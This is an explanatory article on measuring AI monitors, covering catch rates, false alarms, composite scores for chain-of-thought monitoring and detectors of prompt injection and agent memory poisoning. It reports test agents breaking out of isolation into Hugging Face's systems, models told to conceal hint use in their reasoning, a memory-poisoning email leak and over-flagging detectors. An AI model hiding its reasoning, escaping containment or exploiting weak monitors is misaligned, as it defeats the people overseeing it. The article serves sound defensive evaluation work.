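# How to tell a vigilant AI monitor from one that flags everything

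## What a catch rate measures and what it leaves out

An AI monitor is a program that reads an AI system's inputs, outputs or internal activity and marks some cases as suspicious. A case can be a chat message, a message with its reply, one command from an AI agent (a language model that uses tools to carry out a task), or the whole record of an agent's work. Some monitors are classifiers trained for the purpose, and others are general language models with a prompt that describes what to look for. A probe is a much smaller classifier, usually linear, that takes the monitored model's internal activations as input. Ferrao and Kumar (2026) note in *Lightweight Restraints for Powerful Agents* that running a probe takes almost no extra computation, since the model computes those activations anyway.

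To flag a case is to mark it as suspicious. What happens next depends on the system. A chatbot may refuse to answer. In research on AI control, which studies how to use an agent safely even if it is trying to cause harm, people have time to audit only a small share of cases, so they audit the ones the monitor rates most suspicious. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a two-step check in its coding agent. A fast filter gives a yes or no on each risky command, and a slower classifier, which reasons before it answers, rechecks the commands the filter flags. If the classifier agrees with the flag, auto mode blocks the command and the agent has to try something else. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, a human takes over.

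When a flag goes straight to people, its value depends on the attention they give it, and every flag on a harmless case uses up some of that attention. In July 2026, agents under test at OpenAI broke out of their isolation and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the rule that followed. Monitors page researchers and security engineers, who should pause the activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that an alert had already gone off on June 27. On-call staff traced it to agents passing messages through an improvised board, and decided that the evaluation did not need to stop.

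### The four outcomes and the rates

In a hypothetical set of 10,000 exchanges between users and a chatbot, 100 are harmful. A monitor flags 80 of the harmful exchanges and 99 of the benign ones. Each exchange falls into one of four categories, depending on whether it is harmful and whether the monitor flagged it.

| | Harmful (100) | Benign (9,900) |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged (179) | True positives: 80 | False positives, or false alarms: 99 |
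| Not flagged (9,821) | False negatives, or misses: 20 | True negatives: 9,801 |

Nearly every number in the literature on monitors is one of these counts divided by another. The names for these ratios vary from paper to paper, which causes confusion.

| Rate | Calculation | In the example | Other names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catch rate | Flagged harmful cases ÷ all harmful cases | 80 ÷ 100 = 80% | Recall, sensitivity, true positive rate (TPR) |
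| False positive rate (FPR) | Flagged benign cases ÷ all benign cases | 99 ÷ 9,900 = 1% | False alarm rate, 1 − specificity |
| Flag rate | Flagged cases ÷ all cases | 179 ÷ 10,000 = 1.79% | |
| Precision | Flagged harmful cases ÷ flagged cases | 80 ÷ 179 ≈ 45% | Positive predictive value |
| Base rate | Harmful cases ÷ all cases | 100 ÷ 10,000 = 1% | Prevalence |

The catch rate uses only the harmful column. It would be 80% whether the monitor flagged none of the 9,900 benign exchanges or all of them. The miss rate, also called the false negative rate, is 1 minus the catch rate, so it leaves out the benign exchanges too. Precision uses both columns, but it also changes with the base rate, according to Bayes' rule.

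In the main experiment reported in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the company hired 1,053 testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The testers turned down 143 of these commands, or 13.6%, while auto mode blocked 937 of them, or 89%. This large gap shows that people click through prompts, but every command in the comparison was dangerous. A rule that blocked everything would have scored 1,053 out of 1,053, as would a tester who refused every request without reading it.

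Separate evidence suggests that auto mode is not such a rule. In March 2026, Anthropic ran an earlier version on 10,000 real tool calls by its own employees and found a false positive rate of 0.4%. But the 89% comes from a different version of the classifier, so the two figures don't describe the performance of a single system.

The same problem affects whole datasets. COVA-X, a public collection of synthetic text-message scams, contains only harmful conversations, so it cannot be used to measure false positives, even if more harmful conversations are added. *SITO* (Tuzhykov, 2026) does not use it for that reason.

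### Three monitors that ignore what they read

The easiest way to see what the catch rate misses is to score monitors that are useless by design. One flags every case, another never flags, and a third flags each case with probability p, regardless of its contents.

Suppose a monitor flags each case at random with probability p, and there are H harmful cases and B benign ones. On average it flags pH of the harmful cases, so its catch rate is pH ÷ H = p. It also flags pB of the benign cases, so its false positive rate is pB ÷ B = p. Its precision, the share of its flags that are right, is pH ÷ (pH + pB) = H ÷ (H + B), which is the base rate of harmful cases. Raising p can therefore bring the catch rate up to 100% without making any given flag more likely to be right.

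Here are all three on the 10,000 exchanges, with the selective monitor from above. The random monitor has p = 0.8, and its counts are averages.

| Monitor | Harmful cases caught | False alarms | Catch rate | FPR | Flag rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags everything | 100 | 9,900 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 1% |
| Never flags | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% | Undefined |
| Random, p = 0.8 | 80 | 7,920 | 80% | 80% | 80% | 1% |
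| Selective | 80 | 99 | 80% | 1% | 1.79% | 45% |

On catch rate alone, the flag-everything monitor ranks first, and the random monitor ties with the selective one. A reviewer working through the flags would notice the difference between those two within minutes, because nearly half of the selective monitor's flags are real, compared with one in a hundred of the random monitor's.

The never-flag monitor has a perfect false positive rate but catches nothing, so that rate isn't enough on its own either. It also classifies 99% of the 10,000 exchanges correctly, slightly more than the selective monitor's 98.8%, because almost all of them are benign. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) gives the same warning about using accuracy to evaluate safety predictors.

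One model came close to flagging everything in a test reported in *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026). The test gave eight language models 237 worked solutions to hard physics questions and asked them to flag any that contained an error. The errors were honest mistakes, so they are only a stand-in for harmful behaviour, but the scoring is the same. Without a reference answer, DeepSeek V4 Flash flagged 97.2% of the solutions that contained an error and 92.2% of the clean ones. Its reported rates imply that about 46% of its flags were correct. Since 45% of all the solutions contained errors, a flag carried almost no information. Claude Fable 5, which did best of the eight on flawed and clean solutions taken together, caught 72.6% of the flawed solutions and flagged 3.9% of the clean ones. Yeadon and colleagues note that ranking the models by catch rate alone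 would put DeepSeek V4 Flash first.

### Thresholds and the ROC curve

Most monitors give each case a score rather than a yes or no, and flag the cases that score at or above a threshold somebody has picked. *Back to Basics* (2026) describes a monitor for AI agents that takes the user's task and a record of the agent's actions and returns a suspicion score. The case goes to a human supervisor only if the score is above the threshold.

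Each threshold gives one catch rate and one false positive rate, and that pair is called an operating point. Suppose a monitor scores two harmful cases at 0.9 and 0.4 and three benign cases at 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1, and flags every case that scores at or above the threshold. With the threshold at 0.9, it flags one harmful case and no benign ones, so the catch rate is 50% and the false positive rate is 0%. At 0.6, it also flags a benign case, which raises the false positive rate to 33%. At 0.4, it flags both harmful cases and one benign case, so the catch rate is 100% and the false positive rate is still 33%. At 0.1, it flags all five cases, so both rates are 100%.

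The ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve plots these pairs, with the false positive rate on the horizontal axis and the catch rate on the vertical axis. It runs from the bottom left corner, where the monitor never flags, to the top right corner, where it flags everything. Random flagging with probability p has a catch rate and a false positive rate both equal to p, so it traces the straight diagonal between those corners as p goes from 0 to 1. Flagging everything is therefore the upper end of the random line. A monitor that discriminates has points above the diagonal, and points closer to the top left corner are better.

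AUROC, the area under this curve, summarizes the plot in one number. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen harmful case scores higher than a randomly chosen benign one, with a tie counting as half. The five cases above make six harmful-benign pairs. The harmful case scores higher in all but one, where it scores 0.4 and the benign case scores 0.6, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A perfect ranking has an AUROC of 1. A monitor that gives every case the same score ties on every pair and gets 0.5, and random scoring also gets 0.5 on average.

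AUROC therefore measures only the ranking and doesn't depend on where the threshold is set. Tuzhykov found an example in a commercial service that screens messages for fraud and abuse. On English messages about gambling harm, the service's risk score had an AUROC of 1.000, meaning that every harmful message in the test scored higher than every harmless one. Yet the service's decisions missed 14.4% of the harmful messages, where Tuzhykov counted a message as flagged only if the service recommended some action on it, such as blocking or review by a moderator. A cut-off on the risk score could have caught all the harmful messages in that test without any false alarms.

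### How a monitor ends up flagging everything

The reverse mistake is also possible. Any scoring monitor, however good its ranking, flags every case if the threshold is low enough. "Flags everything" therefore primarily describes an operating point, and a monitor can move toward it gradually. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) reports results at several thresholds for one guard model, a language model that screens chats for harm. The false positive rate on ordinary conversations runs from 0.1% to 10%, and the catch rate is for a set of 105 harmful requests. The bottom row applies each false positive rate to the 9,900 benign exchanges of the running example.

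| False positive rate allowed | 0.1% | 0.5% | 1% | 2% | 5% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catch rate | 0% | 8% | 24% | 45% | 62% | 68% |
| False alarms in 9,900 benign exchanges | about 10 | about 50 | 99 | 198 | 495 | 990 |

Every column shows the same model. It catches 24% at one threshold and 68% at another, so either figure reported alone would mostly reflect the choice of threshold.

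A low threshold can also be the right choice. The prompt for auto mode's fast filter tells it to "err on the side of blocking" because a second check follows. Anthropic reports that the filter alone flags 8.5% of harmless actions and misses 6.6% of the dangerous ones that its agents had really attempted. Adding the second check cuts the false positive rate to 0.4% but raises the miss rate to 17%. Both miss rates are rough because the test had only 52 such dangerous actions. On 9,900 benign exchanges, those false positive rates would produce about 840 false alarms with the filter alone and about 40 with both checks. The filter alone would be a poor monitor for a team that had to read every flag by hand, but it is a sensible first stage.

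Ordinary attempts to build or test a better monitor can also raise its catch rate and its false alarms together, even when nobody changes a threshold. In *AutoMonitor-Bench*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a small open model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, on examples of sycophancy and bias, where a cue in the prompt steers an answer away from the truth. The resulting monitor missed little in almost any category of misbehaviour, including categories outside its training data, but its false positive rates ranged from 64% to 93%. The catch rate alone would have made this look like impressive generalisation. When Yang and colleagues changed the prompt to require monitors to quote evidence for each accusation, the monitors missed fewer safety violations, but their false alarms on benign cases in that category rose sharply.

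None of this shows whether a monitor with a very high flag rate still ranks flawed work as more suspicious than sound work. If it does, raising the threshold will fix the problem. DeepSeek V4 Flash's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.473 on the physics solutions, slightly worse than chance, so a different threshold would probably not have helped.

What counts as a case can affect a monitor's measured rates as much as the threshold does. In one variant of their experiment, Yeadon and colleagues showed monitors a solution one step at a time and flagged the whole solution if any step drew a flag. They reported that variant separately, in part because its false positive rate rises with the length of the solution. The increase can be large for agents, which may take hundreds of actions in a session. If errors are independent, a false positive rate of 0.4% per action gives a session of 100 harmless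 actions a 33% chance of at least one false alarm (1 − 0.996^100), and a session of 1,000 a 98% chance. These chances would be lower if errors clustered in a few unusual sessions, so the rate per session is worth measuring directly.

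## Choosing scores that a flag-everything monitor fails

A monitor's catch rate and false positive rate, given together, are enough to show whether it flags everything. Papers that compare many monitors usually give each one a single score, however, and there are several ways to combine the two rates into one. Before trusting such a score, it is worth calculating what a flag-everything monitor would get, because on some popular scores it can get above 0.9.

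### What flagging everything earns

If the base rate is b, a flag-everything monitor has a catch rate of 1, a false positive rate of 1 and a precision of b. Its value on each of the usual scores follows from those three numbers.

Accuracy is the share of cases that the monitor classifies correctly. A monitor that flags everything is right on every harmful case and wrong on every benign one, so its accuracy is b, the share of cases that are harmful.

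F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and catch rate: 2 × precision × catch rate ÷ (precision + catch rate). A monitor that flags everything has a catch rate of 1 and a precision of b, the share of cases that should be flagged, so its F1 is 2b ÷ (1 + b). The formula doesn't include true negatives. When benign cases are scarce, flagging all of them barely lowers precision, and so barely lowers F1.

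Macro-F1 is the average of two F1 scores, one for finding harmful cases and one for finding benign cases. A flag-everything monitor finds no benign cases, so its second score is 0 and its macro-F1 is half the first score, or b ÷ (1 + b), where b is the share of cases that are harmful.

Balanced accuracy is the average of the catch rate and the true negative rate, which is 1 minus the false positive rate. A monitor that flags everything scores (1 + 0) ÷ 2 = 0.5. Youden's J is the catch rate minus the false positive rate, so the same monitor scores 1 − 1 = 0. J equals twice the balanced accuracy minus 1, so the two measures always rank monitors in the same order.

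The Matthews correlation is the ordinary correlation coefficient between two yes/no variables, "flagged" and "harmful". If a monitor flags everything or nothing, the formula divides zero by zero, and the usual convention sets the result to 0. For any other monitor, it equals J × √(b(1 − b) ÷ (q(1 − q))), where b is the base rate and q is the flag rate. It therefore has the same sign as J, but its size depends on the base rate.

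The table gives the flag-everything monitor's score at three base rates. The last column gives the selective monitor's score on a test set where 86.3% of cases are harmful. This is the monitor from the running example, which catches 80% of harmful cases and flags 1% of benign ones.

| Score | Flags everything | b = 2% | b = 50% | b = 86.3% | Selective monitor, b = 86.3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
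| Accuracy | b | 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.86 | 0.83 |
| F1 | 2b ÷ (1 + b) | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| Macro-F1 | b ÷ (1 + b) | 0.02 | 0.33 | 0.46 | 0.75 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.895 |
| Youden's J | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.79 |
| Matthews correlation | 0 by convention | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.59 |
| AUROC | 0.5 if all scores tie | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | Depends on its scores |

On the test set made mostly of attacks, flagging everything beats the selective monitor on both accuracy and F1. The selective monitor still catches 80% of harmful cases and leaves 99% of benign cases alone, but there are so few benign cases that avoiding false alarms barely raises its scores, while the harmful cases it misses lower them a lot. An F1 of 0.9 therefore means very little unless the reader knows what share of the test cases were harmful.

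Macro-F1 is safer, but a useless monitor's score also changes with the base rate. A monitor that never flags gets (1 − b) ÷ (2 − b), which is 0.49 when 2% of cases are harmful. A monitor that always flags or never flags can get close to 0.5 but can't reach it, so a macro-F1 in the 0.3s or 0.4s might be no better than that of a rule that ignores its input. Balanced accuracy and J are easier to interpret because every monitor that ignores its input gets a balanced accuracy of 0.5 and a J of 0, whatever the base rate.

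AUROC needs more care than its row suggests. It ignores the threshold, so a monitor that ranks cases well but flags everything could still get 0.95. Some papers also calculate AUROC for monitors that only answer yes or no. With only two possible scores, the area equals the balanced accuracy at that one operating point.

### G-mean squared

Researchers who study chain-of-thought monitoring have settled on a different composite score, g-mean², which is the catch rate multiplied by the true negative rate. The name reflects that this product is the square of the two rates' geometric mean. A chain of thought is the reasoning that a language model writes out before its answer, and a monitor reads it for signs of misbehaviour or of influences that the answer hides. Researchers at OpenAI introduced the score in 2025 in *Monitoring Monitorability*. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) released the code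 for it in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* and wrote that OpenAI would report results on these evaluations in the system cards of future frontier reasoning models.

The table shows why g-mean² is preferable to F1. As *CoT monitorability* (2026) explains, the aim is to separate how well a monitor can read a model's reasoning from how often the model misbehaves. When the base rate goes from 2% to 86.3%, the selective monitor's F1 rises from 0.70 to 0.89, while its g-mean² stays at 0.8 × 0.99 = 0.79. Monitors that flag everything or nothing both score zero on g-mean², at 1 × 0 and 0 × 1 respectively.

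A monitor that flags at random still scores above 0. If it flags each case with probability p, its catch rate is p and its true negative rate is 1 − p, so its g-mean² is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 for a coin toss. A monitor that catches 20% of harmful cases and never raises a false alarm scores lower, at 0.2 × 1 = 0.20, even though its reliable flags would make it quite useful as one layer among several.

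G-mean² equals J plus the false positive rate times the miss rate. The coin gets its points from this extra term, which is large when a monitor often makes both kinds of error, as random flagging does. J doesn't include the term, so the coin scores 0 on J and the cautious monitor scores 0.20.

### The variant with and without the cue

Most published g-mean² values don't come from this simple product. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju, 2026) describes the score that way in its main text, but its appendix uses a more complicated calculation, which is necessary because of how these tests work.

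Researchers ask a model the same question many times, sometimes with a cue that points to a particular answer and sometimes without. In *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026) added cues such as "Most of your colleagues believe that A is the correct answer" to medical exam questions where A was wrong. The monitor, another language model, reads the reasoning and decides whether the cue influenced the answer. But the model being tested sometimes picks A even without the cue. When it picks A with the cue present, nobody can tell from that one response whether the cue was the reason, so there are no true labels for calculating a catch rate.

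The variant gets round this with an estimate. Fu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Be Monitored*, give an example in which a model reaches the hinted answer 25% of the time without the hint and 85% of the time with it. At least 60 of those 85 percentage points must be due to the hint, so at least 60 ÷ 85, or 71%, of the hinted answers are. Call this share R. A good monitor should flag at least that share of the hinted answers, and the variant gives full marks to one that does:

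- Catch rate = the share of hinted answers that the monitor flags ÷ R, capped at 1.
- True negative rate without the cue = the share of all responses without the cue that the monitor leaves alone.
- True negative rate with the cue = the share left alone among responses where the cue was present but the model gave some other answer.
- Score = catch rate × the geometric mean of the two true negative rates.

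Measuring the true negative rate on two sets of responses can reveal a monitor that only checks whether the reasoning mentions a hint. Such a monitor would have a perfect rate on responses without a hint, but its second rate would be lower if it also flagged responses in which the model considered the hint and rejected it.

A monitor that gives the same answer every time still scores 0, as Lewis-Lim and colleagues point out. If the model follows the cue every time, a question has no negatives with the cue present, and they set that true negative rate to 1. A monitor that flags everything still scores 0 on such a question because its true negative rate without the cue is 0. Fu and colleagues drop the rate without the cue from their version of the score because it barely differed between the models they compared. If someone applied the same convention to that version, a monitor that flags everything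 would get a perfect score on those questions.

The coin-toss problem also applies here, and it is worse. A coin flags half of the hinted answers, so its capped catch rate is 0.5 ÷ R, or 1 if R is below one half. Its true negative rates are both 0.5. Random flagging at other rates can score higher. When R is below one half, the best rate is R, which gives a capped catch rate of 1 and a true negative rate of 1 − R.

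| R, the least share of hinted answers due to the cue | Coin toss | Best random flagging | Catches 20%, no false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| 0.71 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.20 |

These figures assume many responses per question. The last column is for a monitor that flags a fifth of the answers the cue caused and no others, assuming the cue caused no more answers than R implies.

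How low R gets depends on which questions the researchers keep. Xiong and colleagues keep any question on which the cue has a positive effect, and drop a whole test set only if the average effect is 5 percentage points or less. A cue that lifts the hinted answer from 20% to 25% has an R of 0.2, the bottom row of the table. Guan and colleagues now use a stricter filter because, with only 30 responses per condition, many cues that do nothing appear to have a small effect by luck, and those questions can dominate the average. In one of OpenAI's training runs, they lowered the score in a way that looked as if the model was learning to hide its reasoning. The new code uses 60% of the responses to pick questions, keeping only those where the effect is nearly twice its standard error, and calculates the score on the other 40%. This removes most questions with a very low R. But a cue that moves the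 answer from 60% to 90% can pass, and its R is one third, so flagging a third of cases at random would still score about 0.67.

Fu and colleagues show that the capped catch rate is an upper bound on the share of cue-caused answers that the monitor flags. They also derive a lower bound by assuming that as many flags as possible landed on answers the cue did not cause. The lower bound helps in judging whether a model has become easier to monitor. On one set of logic problems, training raised the upper-bound score by 12 points but lowered the lower-bound score by 6. However, the lower-bound score still ranks the coin above the cautious monitor. In the example where R is 0.71, the coin scores 0.15 and the cautious monitor scores 0, because the cautious monitor flags so few answers that all of its flags could in principle be mistakes.

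Published g-mean² values are still useful for comparing models under one fixed monitor, which is mostly how researchers use them. Lewis-Lim and colleagues found that g-mean² fell from 0.87 to 0.62 after they trained a small model to reason very briefly, and a fall like that is hard to attribute to the monitor. The absolute values, however, are misleading. In *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings*, Duzan and Cooper Stickland (2026) tested cues that the prompt doesn't draw attention to, such as a passing remark about an airline's labour practices. They report a g-mean² of 0.16 for everyday choices, 0.18 for hard multiple-choice questions, 0.49 for numeric ratings and 0.81 for coding tasks, compared with roughly 0.7 to 0.8 across OpenAI's original tests.

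The first two are below 0.25, the minimum a coin flip would score, but that doesn't necessarily mean the monitor did worse than a coin. On the everyday choices, it detected the remark's influence in 16% of the cases where the remark had changed the model's decision. Its g-mean² was also 0.16, as you would expect from a monitor with that catch rate that hardly ever raises a false alarm. The main finding is that it missed most of these cases, but its flags were probably worth reading. Higher scores can be ambiguous too. The best average that Xiong and colleagues report for their smaller model is 0.566, and a reader who doesn't know R can't tell how much of that random flagging would have scored. Reporting the catch rate and the two true negative rates beside the composite would make this clear.

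### A score with no penalty for false alarms

MonitorBench, another benchmark for chain-of-thought monitoring, uses only the first half of this calculation. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang, 2026) restates its score as the share of hinted answers that the monitor flags, divided by R and capped at 1. The score ignores the false positive rate. A monitor that flags everything flags all the hinted answers, and since R is never more than 1, it scores a perfect 1. A monitor that decides by coin toss scores at least 0.5.

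Any guard against this has to come from outside the formula. Wang and colleagues checked their monitor by running two other models as judges on one of the tasks, and all three agreed on more than 90% of the cases. Agreement is a reasonable test of whether the result depends on which judge is used, but it can't detect over-flagging, because three judges that flag everything always agree. Fu and colleagues, who evaluated their models on MonitorBench's tasks, added a true negative rate to the score.

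Low scores give some reassurance that a monitor isn't flagging everything. Wang and colleagues studied looped models, which pass their internal state through the same layers several times before producing each word. When they told one such model to conceal its use of a hint on logic problems, its score fell from 77.9% to 41.8% as they raised the number of loops from four to eight. A monitor that flagged everything would have produced 100% both times, so this one clearly left many responses unflagged. High scores are harder to interpret. In another comparison, five of the seven models scored exactly 100% on a set of legal questions. Perhaps they all described their use of the extra information openly, but a monitor that flagged everything would have produced the same scores, and so would one that flagged moderately often on questions with a low R.

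### The best of four detectors

A score that gives no credit to monitors that always return the same answer can still rank a bad monitor first. *Malicious SkillBench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides an example. A skill is a package of instructions and scripts that a user installs to give an AI agent a new ability. A malicious skill can steal passwords or plant a backdoor. The paper's benchmark, MaliciousSkillBench, merges 11 public collections into 9,740 distinct skills, of which 77% are malicious. On a set with that mix, a monitor that flagged everything would score an F1 of 0.87.

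Their hardest test holds out whole collections of skills, so a detector trained on the rest is tested on skills from unfamiliar sources. The test has 839 malicious skills and 545 benign ones. They compared a simple classifier, based only on which words a skill's instructions contain, with three off-the-shelf security scanners at fixed settings. The J column and the last two rows are calculated from their counts.

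| Detector | Catch rate | False positive rate | Macro-F1 | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word classifier | 95.6% | 62.4% | 0.665 | 0.33 |
| SkillFortify | 25.3% | 49.9% | 0.349 | −0.25 |
| Cisco's scanner | 2.5% | 1.1% | 0.308 | 0.01 |
| SkillSpector, without its language model | 0.0% | 0.6% | 0.281 | −0.01 |
| Flags everything | 100% | 100% | 0.377 | 0 |
| Never flags | 0% | 0% | 0.283 | 0 |

Macro-F1 is a poor check here even on constant monitors, because flagging everything scores higher than all three scanners, including Cisco's, which does slightly better than chance. J correctly ranks Cisco's scanner above flagging everything. SkillFortify's J is negative because it flagged benign skills about twice as often as malicious ones.

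The word classifier ranks first on macro-F1 and J, and the same counts also put it first on accuracy, F1, balanced accuracy, the Matthews correlation and the simple g-mean². It does discriminate between malicious and benign skills, but it flagged 340 of the 545 benign ones. Someone who installed ten harmless skills from new sources could expect it to flag about six, and most people would soon turn it off. When the test skills came from the same collections as the training data, it flagged only 9.4% of the benign ones and its macro-F1 was 0.932. Wang, Liu and colleagues conclude that it mistakes the unfamiliar conventions of harmless skills for signs of malice. Balancing the two classes in training raised its macro-F1 on new sources to 0.710 and lowered its false positive rate to 43.3%, which is still far too high.

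J ranks the word classifier first because it gives a percentage point of catch rate the same weight as a percentage point of false positive rate. The word classifier caught 95.6% of malicious skills with a false positive rate of 62.4%, so it scores 33.2 points. Cisco's scanner caught 2.5% with a false positive rate of 1.1%, so it scores 1.4. Nobody who has to deal with the false alarms would accept that weighting, but every composite score has a weighting built in, whether or not its users have thought about it. A ceiling on false positives, set before the comparison, would have ruled out the word classifier. With a ceiling of 2%, Cisco's scanner would have won despite missing 97.5% of the malicious skills, and readers would have seen at once that none of the four tools was fit to use.

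## Choosing the benign cases to test on

A limit on false positives means little unless the reader knows which benign cases it applies to, because using a different set can change a monitor's false positive rate more than tenfold. *Utility Under Attack* (Karunanidhi, 2026) compared detectors of prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions to a language model in text the model reads. One benign set came from Dolly, a public collection of everyday instructions. Similar data is often used as the benign set for deception probes. Another was NotInject, which contains 339 harmless sentences with words that are common in attacks, such as "ignore".

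A ProtectAI detector caught 41.4% of the direct injections in the test, and flagged 3.9% of the Dolly texts and 42.8% of the NotInject sentences. Its Youden's J is 0.375 when the benign cases come from Dolly, which suggests a detector that misses many attacks but is fairly selective. J falls to about zero with NotInject, because the detector flagged harmless sentences containing suspicious words about as often as real attacks. Both results are correct, but reporting only one would mislead readers.

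### Four kinds of benign case

Suppose an AI agent handles email for a company, and a monitor has to flag any session in which the agent leaks information to an outsider. The benign sessions in a test of this monitor could be of four kinds.

| Kind | Example | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary traffic | A random sample of last month's sessions | How many false alarms will reviewers get? |
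| Benign cases from the same domain | Sessions in which the agent sends harmless email | Does the monitor respond to leaks, or just to email? |
| Hard negatives | Sessions in which the agent looks up a client's address and sends the client a file, as it should | Does the monitor rely on features that leaks share with proper work? |
| Failed attacks | Sessions in which an attacker planted an instruction and the agent did not follow it | Can the monitor tell a leak from an attempted leak? |

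Only ordinary traffic gives a direct estimate of the workload. Its labels are less certain because nobody has checked that every case is harmless, so someone should read a sample of the flags. *The Price of Safety* (2026) did this for a defence that filters an agent's stored memories. On benign traffic, the filter dropped 2.2% of the memories it judged but withheld memory from 14.9% of questions, so the rate depended on the unit counted. A hand check of 50 dropped memories found that only 2 deserved it. Two other defences in the same study never fired, but that doesn't show they were working, since a disabled defence would give the same result.

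Benign cases from the same domain matter most when the harmful and benign test cases come from different places, because a monitor can then score well by recognising the place. The domain should also be the one where the monitor will work. Kholkar and Ahuja (2025), in *CAPTURE*, wrote attacks and benign prompts for six kinds of assistant, and put words that tend to trigger detectors into the benign ones. Two of the detectors they tested caught nearly every attack on the travel and coding assistants:

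| Detector | Benign travel prompts flagged | Benign Python prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| PromptGuard | 100% | 24.1% |
| Deepset | 16.9% | 100% |

A team building a travel assistant and a team building a coding assistant would choose opposite detectors. PromptGuard caught every attack in all six domains, but it also flagged at least 99.7% of the benign prompts in five of them.

### A detector tested against failed attacks

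A test can also use failed attacks as its only negatives. *Forensic Trajectory Signatures for Agent Memory Poisoning Detection* (Leong, 2026) studies an attack that unfolds over several sessions. The attacker plants a document containing a rule that includes the attacker's email address. An agent retrieves the document and saves the rule in long-term memory. In a later session, the agent recalls the rule and sends an email to that address.

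Leong's detector uses only the log of the agent's tool calls, not the contents or recipients of any email. It computes 19 features, such as how many times the agent called each tool and in what order, and passes them to a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees. The idea is sensible because, in this set-up, the agent can list the names of its stored facts but has to make a separate recall to read one. To get the attacker's address from memory, it therefore has to make a recall before it sends the email.

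The original test used 2,520 attacked sessions, covering nine models with either no defence or one of six defences. The agent leaked in 1,919 sessions and not in the other 601. The detector caught 98.4% of the leaking sessions, with a false positive rate of 10.3% and an AUROC of 0.990. A one-line rule that flagged any session with a recall before a send did almost as well. It caught 97.9%, with a false positive rate of about 6.7%, calculated from its reported accuracy.

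All 601 negatives were sessions in which an attacker had poisoned the agent's memory but the agent didn't leak. More than half of them, 320, came from a single defence that takes the recall tool away from the agent. None came from an agent doing its normal work. The 10.3% therefore shows how well the detector separates successful attacks from unsuccessful ones, but it doesn't measure how often the detector would interrupt an agent that nobody had attacked.

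Leong then ran 4,160 benign sessions with 13 models. Each agent had up to five harmless facts in memory, such as meeting times and deadlines, and had to email its team. The detector flagged 1,713 sessions, or 41.2%. It flagged every session in which the agent recalled something before sending, and none of the other 2,447.

For that one class of behaviour, the monitor flags everything. It flagged every successful attack that went through a recall and every harmless session that went through one, so the catch rate and the false positive rate are both 100% and J is 0. A different threshold is unlikely to help, because a leak and a proper email can produce logs that differ only in the recipient, and the detector's features don't include the recipient.

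The 41.2% rate is an average of 100% for sessions in which the agent consulted its memory before emailing and 0% for the rest, so it depends on how often the agents in the test did so. The rate was 24.7% when the instructions made recall optional and 57.6% when they made it mandatory. It was 0% for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which sent their emails without looking anything up, and between 76% and 100% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two Gemini models, which checked first. These differences between models also depend on the tools. When Leong gave GPT-4.1 a search tool for its memory in place of exact lookup, it searched before emailing in 33 of 40 benign sessions. Most operators would want their agents to check their notes before writing to people, but they could then expect an alert on nearly every such session.

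An obvious repair is to flag a session only if the email also goes outside the company. This rule flagged none of the 4,160 benign sessions, but only because every email in them went to an internal address, so the set was too easy for the repaired detector too. Leong tested the repair again on tasks that required writing to a client, vendor or auditor. The combined rule flagged 58 of 129 legitimate external emails, or 45%. Leong withdrew an earlier suggestion to add a second check of this kind.

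### How to label failed attacks

The right label for a failed attack depends on what the monitor is supposed to find. If it screens incoming text for attacks, a failed attack is a positive, because the attack was in the text even though the model didn't obey it. If it looks for leaks, a session without a leak is a negative.

Some cases don't clearly fit either label. In a smaller comparison of seven models, Leong found that Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4.1-mini recalled the planted rule in all 20 of their sessions and then emailed only the legitimate recipient. A strict test of leak detection would count a flag on any of these sessions as a false alarm. A security team would still want the alert, because the poisoned rule is still in memory and another model might follow it.

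Whatever the monitor is for, the safest course is to give failed attacks their own label and report the share flagged separately. Including them in the benign set can raise or lower the measured false positive rate. It makes a good input screen seem to flag too much, because its correct flags count as errors, and it made Leong's detector look about four times as selective as it was on benign work.

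### Trigger words and over-refusal

Li and Liu (2024) introduced NotInject in *InjecGuard*. They use the term over-defence for a detector's tendency to flag harmless sentences that contain words typical of prompt injections. In one of their examples, a user asks whether it is safe to ignore a warning in some code, and ProtectAI's detector classifies the question as an attack.

To build the set, Li and Liu ranked words by frequency in a collection of attacks and in a collection of ordinary requests, and picked those that ranked much higher among the attacks. A language model and three people with security expertise removed irrelevant words, which left 113. The language model then used these trigger words to write harmless sentences, 113 each with one, two and three trigger words. Li and Liu checked by hand that none contained an attack.

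All four open-source detectors tested classified fewer than 60% of these sentences correctly. Every sentence is harmless, so each detector had a false positive rate above 40%. ProtectAI's detector was one of the four, so the 42.8% that Karunanidhi reported for it is consistent with this result. The agreement is useful because Karunanidhi works for the maker of a competing product.

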